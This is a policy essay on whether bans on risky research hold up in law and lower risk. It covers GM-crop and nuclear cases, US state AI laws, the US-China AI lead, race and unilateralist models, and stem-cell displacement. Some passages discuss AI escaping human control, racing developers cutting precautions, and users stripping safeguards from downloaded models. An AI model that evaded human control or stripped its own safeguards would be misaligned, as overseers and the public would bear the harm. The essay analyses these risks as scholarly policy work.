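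The department gives up its authority over a modified crop once it decides that the crop is not a pest. The judges held that federal law then left counties free to ban the crop, but that state law prevented Hawaii's counties, including Maui, from doing so. The state had no rule aimed at genetically modified crops, but it had a broad set of statutes on harmful plants, and the judges inferred that the legislature had meant these to be uniform across the islands.

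Neighbouring Kauai's council had regulated modified crops by ordinary ordinance, and Gravel2Gavel's *9th Circuit Holds Hawaii County Ordinances Regulating Genetically-Engineered Plants and Cultivation Are Preempted* reports that the same court struck that down too, so Maui's direct vote gave its ban no extra protection. Voters in Jackson County, Oregon, also banned modified crops in 2014, and their ban survived because the legislature had exempted the county from a state law that pre-empted such local rules.

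### Austria and the reactor across the border

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up their first nuclear power station, which was already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The no side won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The plant never opened, and a month later parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for the country's energy supply. The ban did not cover research, and a small research reactor in Vienna kept running.

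No higher law has cancelled that decision. But Austrians could not vote on reactors in neighbouring countries, and in 2000 the Czech power company ČEZ started a nuclear plant at Temelín, 50 kilometres from the border. The province of Upper Austria, which owned farmland nearby, sued ČEZ in a Linz court in 2001.

Austrian law lets landowners seek a court order against a neighbour whose activities interfere with their land. But if the Austrian authorities have licensed the neighbour's plant, the landowner can claim only compensation. Austria's supreme court held in 2006 that foreign licences did not have this effect, so a judge in Linz could in theory have ordered the Czech company ČEZ to modify its Temelín nuclear plant or shut it down.

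By then the Czech Republic had joined the European Union, and the Linz court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether Austria could treat the two kinds of licence differently. In *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), the judges ruled that it could not. Companies that run plants abroad are usually foreign, so a rule that disregards foreign licences amounts to discrimination by nationality. A state can defend such a rule only with objective reasons unrelated to nationality, and the rule must be proportionate to them. The judges did not accept protecting Austrian industry as a reason. They also rejected protecting health, because the Euratom Treaty, which governs civil nuclear energy in the EU, already provides for common radiation standards and checks on compliance. Austrian courts had to give the Czech licence the same effect as an Austrian one or set aside the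 Austrian rule.

World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* gives the outcome in its headline, but the judges ruled on a narrower ground than that suggests, which was unequal treatment. Austria might have met their objection by letting landowners seek the closure of licensed Austrian plants as well, though few governments would expose their own industry to that. The French government also argued that Euratom law barred such orders against foreign plants in any case, but the judges did not need to decide that point.

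According to the scholarly commentary *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, the underlying question is who ultimately decides the level of radiation protection. For Temelín, the Czech authorities decided this within European standards, and Austrian voters had no part in choosing those authorities. Austria got more from negotiation. In 2001 the two governments agreed on a series of commitments about the plant, and they reaffirmed them when the Czech Republic signed its EU accession treaty.

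### The European moratorium at the WTO

In June 1999 five EU governments declared they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops and foods until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU approved no new ones for almost five years. No legislature had enacted this halt, and the EU later denied that it amounted to a moratorium, but it reflected public opinion. In Austria, for example, about 1.2 million people, a fifth of the electorate, had signed a petition against gene technology in 1997. Several governments also banned individual crops that the EU had already approved.

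The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel issued its report, *EC–Biotech*, in September 2006. The main treaty at issue covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. It requires governments to base these measures on a scientific risk assessment and to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay".

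The moratorium failed only because the EU had left applications undecided for too long. The panel reasoned that postponing decisions was not itself a health measure, so it needed no risk assessment. The panel did not rule that modified crops were safe or that the EU had to approve them. On this reasoning, a prompt refusal backed by a risk assessment might have been lawful. The national bans, including Austria's, failed for a more serious reason. They lacked a proper risk assessment, and the panel found that there was enough evidence to carry one out.

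A WTO ruling does not cancel a law, but if the losing government fails to comply, the winners may raise tariffs against it. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, and it later settled with Canada and Argentina. In 2015 it changed its law so that member states could ban growing modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and most of them did so for all or part of their territory. Opponents of the crops thus got much of what they wanted by changing the higher law. Field trials had a separate approval procedure, so the ruling had little direct effect on research. Nobody brought a WTO case against the Swiss moratorium, which did not restrict imports.

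### The price of Germany's nuclear exit

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the country's nuclear power stations by the end of 2022. The decision did not cover research reactors. Eight power reactors immediately lost their right to operate. The Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall was a part-owner of two of them, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. It had reason to feel misled, since parliament had extended the reactors' permitted operating lives only the previous autumn.

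In 2012 the company filed for arbitration at a World Bank centre in Washington, seeking about €4.7 billion. It relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets an investor from one member country bring a claim directly against the government of another. The investor has to show that the government treated it unfairly or took its property without compensation. The arbitrators can award money but would not normally order a country to reopen a reactor.

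The arbitrators never ruled on the merits of Vattenfall's claim. In a separate case brought by the power companies, Germany's constitutional court held in 2016 that the nuclear exit was lawful. It also held that parliament owed the companies compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce and for some investments they had made in reliance on the earlier extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.4 billion of this and dropped its claim. The last German reactors closed in April 2023.

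The parliamentary vote therefore took full effect, but the state had to pay compensation. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this, because the German companies, which could not use it, were also compensated. Critics of investment treaties argue that the threat of such claims deters governments from regulating. Supporters reply that nobody would build a power station if a new majority could make it worthless without paying. A laboratory or data centre can also be a foreign investment, so a government that closed one could face a similar claim.

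### State AI laws and federal pre-emption

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so American states have written their own. Some regulate how AI is used, such as Colorado's 2024 act on systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Others come closer to regulating research, such as the California and New York laws that require developers of frontier AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

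President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to stop state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order required the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement declaring that federal law already pre-empts acts like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

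None of this cancels a state law by itself. In the Maui case, the Ninth Circuit held that a federal agency can pre-empt local law only through rules with the force of law, and it gave little weight to a White House document urging national consistency in biotechnology. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, likewise argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override the states. The Justice Department can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from out-of-state farms that did not meet its welfare standards.

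Colorado nevertheless replaced its act before any court had ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. The state had already postponed the original act, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already likely.

An act of Congress would be a much stronger basis for pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft covered state laws "related to AI development", which could include most limits on frontier research.

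The two members' bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill would therefore restrict states most where their laws come closest to dangerous research. A state ban on building superintelligence might survive, because it does not obviously fall into any of the three areas.

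Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a Republican alternative, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (TRUMP AMERICA AI Act). It combines pre-emption with new federal duties for AI companies, including an evaluation programme for advanced systems.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports arguments for and against federal preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that companies need one national standard because states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting rules. He argued that small firms would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that Congress could learn from their experiments.

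Schruers's point about small firms applies less to frontier AI, since the few companies that develop it can afford lawyers in every state. The case for federal control is still stronger for frontier AI because catastrophic risks cross state lines, as Fiefia himself accepts. But a national rule protects people only if it is strong enough. Roll Call reports that one safety group thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

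The November elections made a broad federal override less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the new Democratic majorities mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan adopted that position on 19 November, when she proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill. A presidential veto could still stop such a bill. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono sees the veto as an opening for light federal regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, 2026).

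The executive order and the task force remain in place, as the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out. For the next two years neither party looks able to pass the statute it wants. State laws will probably stay in force while the Justice Department challenges some of them in court.

### Which restrictions survive

Local votes are the easiest to override. A state can bar its cities and counties from legislating on a subject, sometimes without having regulated it in any detail itself, and Indiana could block Bloomington's superintelligence ordinance this way if the council revived it. An act of Congress is much harder to override, since only the Constitution ranks above it within the United States. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would be hard to overturn if it passed, although companies might claim compensation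 for what they had already built.

National restrictions tend to hold when they apply equally to domestic and foreign companies and stay within the country's own territory. Austria's ban on nuclear power met both conditions, unlike the suit against Temelín, which met neither. A formal decision backed by a risk assessment is also easier to defend than an undeclared delay. Acting early helps too. Austria stopped its only nuclear power station, which Austrian utilities owned, before it opened, while Germany closed reactors in which a foreign company had already invested. This favours restricting a research field before companies have built large facilities, though there is usually less evidence of danger at that stage.

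Trade law is a smaller threat to limits on research than to limits on products. A country that forbids an experiment in its own laboratories isn't restricting imports, so exporters have little to complain about. The risk would grow if the country also blocked products developed through such experiments elsewhere, as the Swiss initiative of 2022 would have done.

A national permit system may be the greater threat to local limits on research. Maui's voters could not ban field trials because a federal agency already regulated the trials. If Congress created a licensing system for frontier AI, courts might likewise rule that it overrode state and city bans, unless the act expressly preserved them.

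## How far a ban in one country lowers the risk

Even a national ban that survives every legal challenge stops research only in that country. Opponents of such bans say that if one country stops, others will do the work instead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument about China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

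How far a ban in one country lowers the risk depends on how the research does harm. A virus can escape from a laboratory in any country in any year, so closing any one laboratory removes some of the risk. The first developer to build superintelligence, however, might determine what happens to everyone, and a ban in one country might then change only who builds it and when.

### Accidents

Let r1 be the chance that one country's research causes a catastrophe in a given year, r2 the chance for a second country, and so on. If accidents in different countries are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

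1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)(1 − r3)…

When the risks are small, this is almost the same as adding them together.

Suppose research in one country carries a risk of 0.6 per cent a year and research in the rest of the world carries a risk of 0.4 per cent. If the country bans the research, some of it moves abroad, where it is 1.5 times as dangerous. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Policy | Risk at home | Risk abroad | Total per year | Chance of a catastrophe within 50 years |
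|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 39% |
| Ban, no work moves | 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Ban, 30% of the work moves | 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 29% |
| Ban, 80% of the work moves | 0 | 1.12% | 1.12% | 43% |
| Safety rule that halves the danger at home, 10% of the work moves | 0.27% | 0.49% | 0.76% | 32% |

A ban lowers total risk if the share of work that moves, multiplied by its relative danger abroad, is less than one. The product is 0.45 in the third row and 1.2 in the fourth. If work is 1.5 times as dangerous abroad, the ban raises total risk once more than two-thirds of the work leaves. If the work is no more dangerous abroad than at home, a ban cannot raise total risk even if every laboratory relocates. A milder rule can lower risk more than a ban if it drives away much less research. In the last row's example, the safety rule leaves less total risk than the ban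 if the ban would displace more than 40 per cent of the work.

The condition does not depend on how much risk other countries already create. A ban can achieve less when other countries do the same research, but their research is no reason to expect the ban to backfire.

It is hard to measure how much research would move abroad and how much more or less dangerous it would be there. The next section looks at how much research has moved after past restrictions. The best evidence on relative danger is the King's College London scores for laboratory rules, which tend to be lower in autocracies. That suggests displaced work would often become more dangerous, but the scores do not measure compliance, and nobody has reliable accident rates by country. The formula also leaves out the benefits of research. If the banned research would have helped to prevent natural pandemics, the ban increases the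 risk of those pandemics while reducing the risk from the research itself.

### When the first success decides the outcome

Many people who fear superintelligence expect the first superintelligent system to be powerful enough to determine what happens to everyone. If so, closing one country's laboratories does not remove part of the risk, because a developer elsewhere can produce the same result a little later.

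A ban in the leading country delays the risk by the length of its lead over the nearest foreign rival, provided the rival keeps up its speed. A ban in any other country, such as Switzerland, would not delay it. An American ban such as the one Sanders and Casar propose would therefore delay the risk by the length of the American lead over China.

Delay lowers the risk only if the follower, given the extra months, would build a safer system than the leader would have built without them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an American superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one 30 per cent. The ban would lower the risk only if safety research during the delay cut the Chinese figure by more than a third, to below 20 per cent.

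In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject the assumption behind the case for racing, that an American system would be much safer than a Chinese one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. They expect humans to lose control of any superintelligence built soon, so they think an American success would be little better than a Chinese one and even a short delay is worth having. But they think a very long delay is needed, perhaps decades, so they want countries to halt together.

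### How long the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the gap at six and a half months.

Other estimates of the gap range from two to nine months, and some reports claim it has almost closed. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose to report implied about two. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and included some that are not public, so developers could not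 have trained their models on them. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to the best American model's 96, but only 44 against 78 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

CAISI is part of a government that might want to show a large American lead, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average. DeepSeek's own assessment is less favorable than its test results suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company concedes a gap of three to six months in its technical paper.

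The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall, but in hacking it matched one from only four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

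Harder hacking tasks, however, show a wide gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Claims that the gap has closed are usually based on test scores, but calculating the delay requires the gap in months. Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. A lead of a few per cent can still represent many months of work, because scores bunch together once the best models answer nearly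 every question on a test.

A gap in scores can be converted into months in more than one way. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months, or eight points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The two methods give different results when progress comes in jumps.

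America's lead over China in AI could also change soon. In *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls it "narrow and fragile". By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested it could instead widen to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy.

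Six to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of the American lead, so a ban in the United States alone would delay the danger by a little over half a year if Chinese developers kept their present speed. The comparisons behind this estimate cover mostly released models, and the true lead could be longer if American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do.

### The chance that somebody goes ahead

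When many countries can take a dangerous step, one country's bad judgement may be enough to make it happen. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects everyone.

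All the actors in their model are unselfish. Each tries to judge whether the step would be good for the world, but makes some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has a chance p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10 per cent, that chance is 41 per cent with five actors and 88 per cent with twenty.

A ban in one country removes one actor, which lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead from 41 to 34 per cent when there are five actors, but only from 88 to 86 per cent when there are twenty. If all twenty instead became more cautious, so that each had a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the overall chance would fall to 18 per cent. When many countries could take a step, a shared standard of caution therefore lowers the risk far more than a ban in one of them.

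Bostrom and colleagues accept that someone else may well go ahead, but they reject this as a reason for a country to go first. A government that is alone in favour should take the others' refusal as evidence that it has overestimated the benefits. They calculate that, if the actors' errors are as large as the usual variation in a step's true value, each of two actors should go ahead only when it estimates that value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. The curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block something good, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

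Critics doubt that the argument should have much influence in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends lone action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is weaker for actors who take into account that they might be wrong.

The percentages are also correct only if countries err independently. Governments that read the same studies and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements matched perfectly, the chance that someone went ahead would stay at 10 per cent however many countries there were. Above all, the argument holds only if one actor is enough to cause the harm. This is true of publishing a method for making a virus more transmissible, but less true of climate engineering, where other governments would have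 time to object and the cooling would fade after the releases stopped.

### How competition erodes safety

A race can also make each competitor more careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

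Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity towards that rival, ranging from 1 with no enmity to 0, as bad as a disaster, at maximum enmity.

Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds danger. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the enmity times the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

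The table applies their formulas to a race with maximum enmity, where capability ranges from 0 to 2. Dropping every precaution is therefore worth as much as half that range.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

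Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than taking risks does. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks, and published comparisons of American and Chinese models let teams see how close their rivals are. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

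A ban in the leading country can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which teams remain. When every team's capability is known and enmity is at its maximum, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a limit of 1. Take three teams with invented capabilities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9. The leader is 0.5 ahead, so its safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a ban removes the leader, the next team is only 0.1 ahead of the last, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.6, the same ban lowers the chance from 90 per cent to 20 per cent.

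After an American ban, the race would probably be among closely matched Chinese companies, which is the more dangerous arrangement in this model. The Chinese government might restrain them, but the model does not include governments. It is also not based on data about real developers, so its percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting.

### Whether rivals would carry on at the same speed

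The delay calculation assumed that Chinese progress would continue unchanged. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers save effort by following American ones. They can train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

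On that estimate, copying moves Chinese companies forward by about half a year or a little more. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk also considers limits on the computing power that American companies use, and expects that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, since China is short of chips.

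A complete halt would differ, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, but would then have to advance on their own. Suppose a superintelligence is two years of American progress beyond today's best models, and Chinese developers take seven months to reach today's level. If they then advanced at the present American speed, the ban would delay superintelligence by seven months. At three-quarters of that speed the delay would be 15 months, and at half speed 31. These speeds are invented, but they show that the delay depends more on how fast China could advance alone than on the exact size of today's lead.

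Some evidence suggests that China would struggle to advance AI alone. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Chinese companies depend heavily on American chips. But several Chinese companies deny that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) explains their progress, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

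A rival may also be racing only because the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team in a race cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. In principle, teams could also add precautions in response to each other. Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which helped start the British programme. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

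This reply is less reliable than the one about copying. China has commercial and military reasons to develop AI whatever the United States does, and no leading country has yet halted frontier AI, so we don't know how others would respond. If fear is the main motive on both sides, though, a treaty would address it more directly than a ban in one country.

### Loosening rules to keep up

Governments that worry about losing a race may weaken the rules they already have. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy. Supporters of weakening the rules promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security, and he disputes all three.

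Abiri argues that a lead does not last, pointing out that the difference in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is again a difference in scores. Measured in months, the lead has been short but persistent, so he overstates how quickly advantages vanish. He has a stronger case for doubting that a few extra months of speed could justify giving up safety rules permanently.

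Abiri argues that clear rules encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This may be true of well-designed safety rules, but it does not support the case for a ban, because a company cannot use innovation to get around a ban on its main product.

His argument about security is the most persuasive. He expects AI without safeguards to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later on, and eventually to escape human control. Developing these abilities quickly does not confine them to the United States if rivals can match them within months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, and users who run a downloaded model themselves can remove its safeguards.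 An American company that rushes to release a new ability may therefore make it available to everyone without restrictions sooner.

Some supporters of slowing down want a larger lead first. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. On current estimates, that would allow a slowdown of well under a year. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that anxiety about China can therefore justify postponing limits indefinitely. Amodei would have to state a threshold to avoid this, and he would also have to show that slower American progress would leave Chinese progress unchanged.

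Loosening safety rules can also raise the risk of laboratory accidents more than an ineffective ban does. Suppose the country in the earlier invented example relaxes its rules to keep its laboratories from leaving, and its own risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent a year. The world's total risk becomes 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.12 per cent when a ban drove 80 per cent of the work abroad. If the other countries relax their rules to the same degree, the total reaches 1.5 per cent.

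## Whether research moved when one country restricted it

The effect of a national restriction depends partly on displacement, the movement of restricted research, or of its researchers and money, to a place with looser rules. Opponents of restrictions often assume displacement will happen, as Swiss scientists did in 1998. The best evidence comes from embryonic stem cell research, some of which moved abroad, though much of it stayed in the United States with other funding.

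A fall in one country's output does not prove that research moved abroad, because scientists may have given up the work or switched to a related subject. Growth abroad does not prove it either, because science in China and South Korea was expanding quickly anyway. Most of the cases below involve research that people opposed on ethical grounds, not research that could cause mass harm, so they are only a rough guide to how virologists or AI developers would behave.

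### The American limit on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, by a method that destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, each a stock of cells that descend from one embryo and keep multiplying in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work. Bush said that more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later only 21 did, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

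*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) contains the most careful estimate of the effect. The researchers measured follow-on research by counting the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, all published before the policy. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it. If the American share of follow-on research fell further in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

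One study found that American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the expected level. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while those at other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Scientists with rich donors or foreign partners could therefore largely avoid the restriction, which mainly affected those who depended on federal grants.

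The timing weakens this evidence. American output was already 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and experiments usually take six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that uncertainty may also explain part of the later decline. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less because scientists who could not get money for work on human embryonic cells could easily switch to animal or adult cells.

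The percentages would also exaggerate any displacement, because they compare American output with foreign output. Suppose each side would have published 50 papers, but 10 of the American ones move abroad. The ratio of American to foreign papers then falls by a third, from 50:50 to 40:60, although only a fifth of the American research has moved.

### Why the studies disagree

An earlier count, by Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, also found a gap. It covered 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 whose scientists had used or created human embryonic stem cells. From 2002, teams outside the United States pulled significantly ahead of American teams in publications. But American institutions kept entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were American. This suggests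 that the policy slowed American research without driving scientists out of the field.

Studies that cover more years found less harm to American research. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, examined 1,847 papers published between 1999 and 2010. The United States produced 34 per cent of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total American output after a brief lag. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, found that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

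The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and count different papers. Owen-Smith and McCormick stopped counting in 2004, when American research had only begun to recover. Studies that count every paper citing Thomson's breakthrough tend to find an American decline, while those that count only papers using the cells mostly do not.

In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) offer another explanation, that the policy mainly affected one kind of work. Federal money could still pay for experiments on the old lines but not for deriving new ones. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers by subject and calculated the American share of the papers in each.

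| American share of papers | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving new stem-cell lines | 25% | 14% | 27% |
| Turning stem cells into other cell types | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| All human embryonic stem-cell research | 22% | 30% | 31% |
| RNA interference, for comparison | 47% | 39% | 34% |

While the American share of derivation research fell, the British and Chinese shares each rose by about 17 percentage points and the South Korean share rose by eight. This is the clearest sign in the stem-cell evidence that research moved to other countries, but it rests on very few papers. Americans published two on derivation in the first period and five in the second.

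Four of those five had foreign co-authors. Over the decade, 70 per cent of American derivation papers had them, compared with 37 per cent of American papers on turning stem cells into other types. Much of the work therefore seems to have moved abroad through collaboration. An American scientist could stay in the United States and study cells that a partner had derived in a country with looser rules.

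Countries with stricter rules than the United States did worse in human embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as constrained. These countries together produced 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. A legal ban may therefore reduce research much more than a limit on funding does. However, the public attitudes that led to these laws might have discouraged the work anyway, and the figures do not show whether the missing research moved abroad or never took place.

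### California's vote to pay for the research

On 2 November 2004, Californians voted on Proposition 71, a citizens' initiative to fund stem-cell research that the federal government would not fund. It passed with 59 per cent of the vote. The measure allowed the state to borrow $3 billion to spend over ten years, and it added a right to conduct stem-cell research to the state constitution. Supporters promised cures and profits, and a study they commissioned predicted direct economic benefits of at least $6.4 billion for the state. Opponents sued, and the state could not sell the bonds until 2007.

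Other states followed with smaller programmes. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million for this research, nearly three times what the federal government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on it the next year. Publications grew quickly in states that had begun funding the research early and declined in states that never funded it, and California came to produce 30 per cent of American publications. The national restriction had moved research more visibly between states than between countries.

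The American recovery began in 2004, but no state handed out research money before December 2005, so Proposition 71 did not start it. Private money was probably the first substitute for federal grants.

Few scientists seem to have emigrated. The best-known case is Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He cited political uncertainty, but decided to go before Bush announced his policy. Levine also surveyed 378 stem-cell scientists and 1,029 other medical researchers in the United States. Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush* reports that the stem-cell scientists were 5.3 times as likely as the others to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year. But a job offer doesn't show that a scientist moved, and scientists in a fashionable field would receive more offers under any policy.

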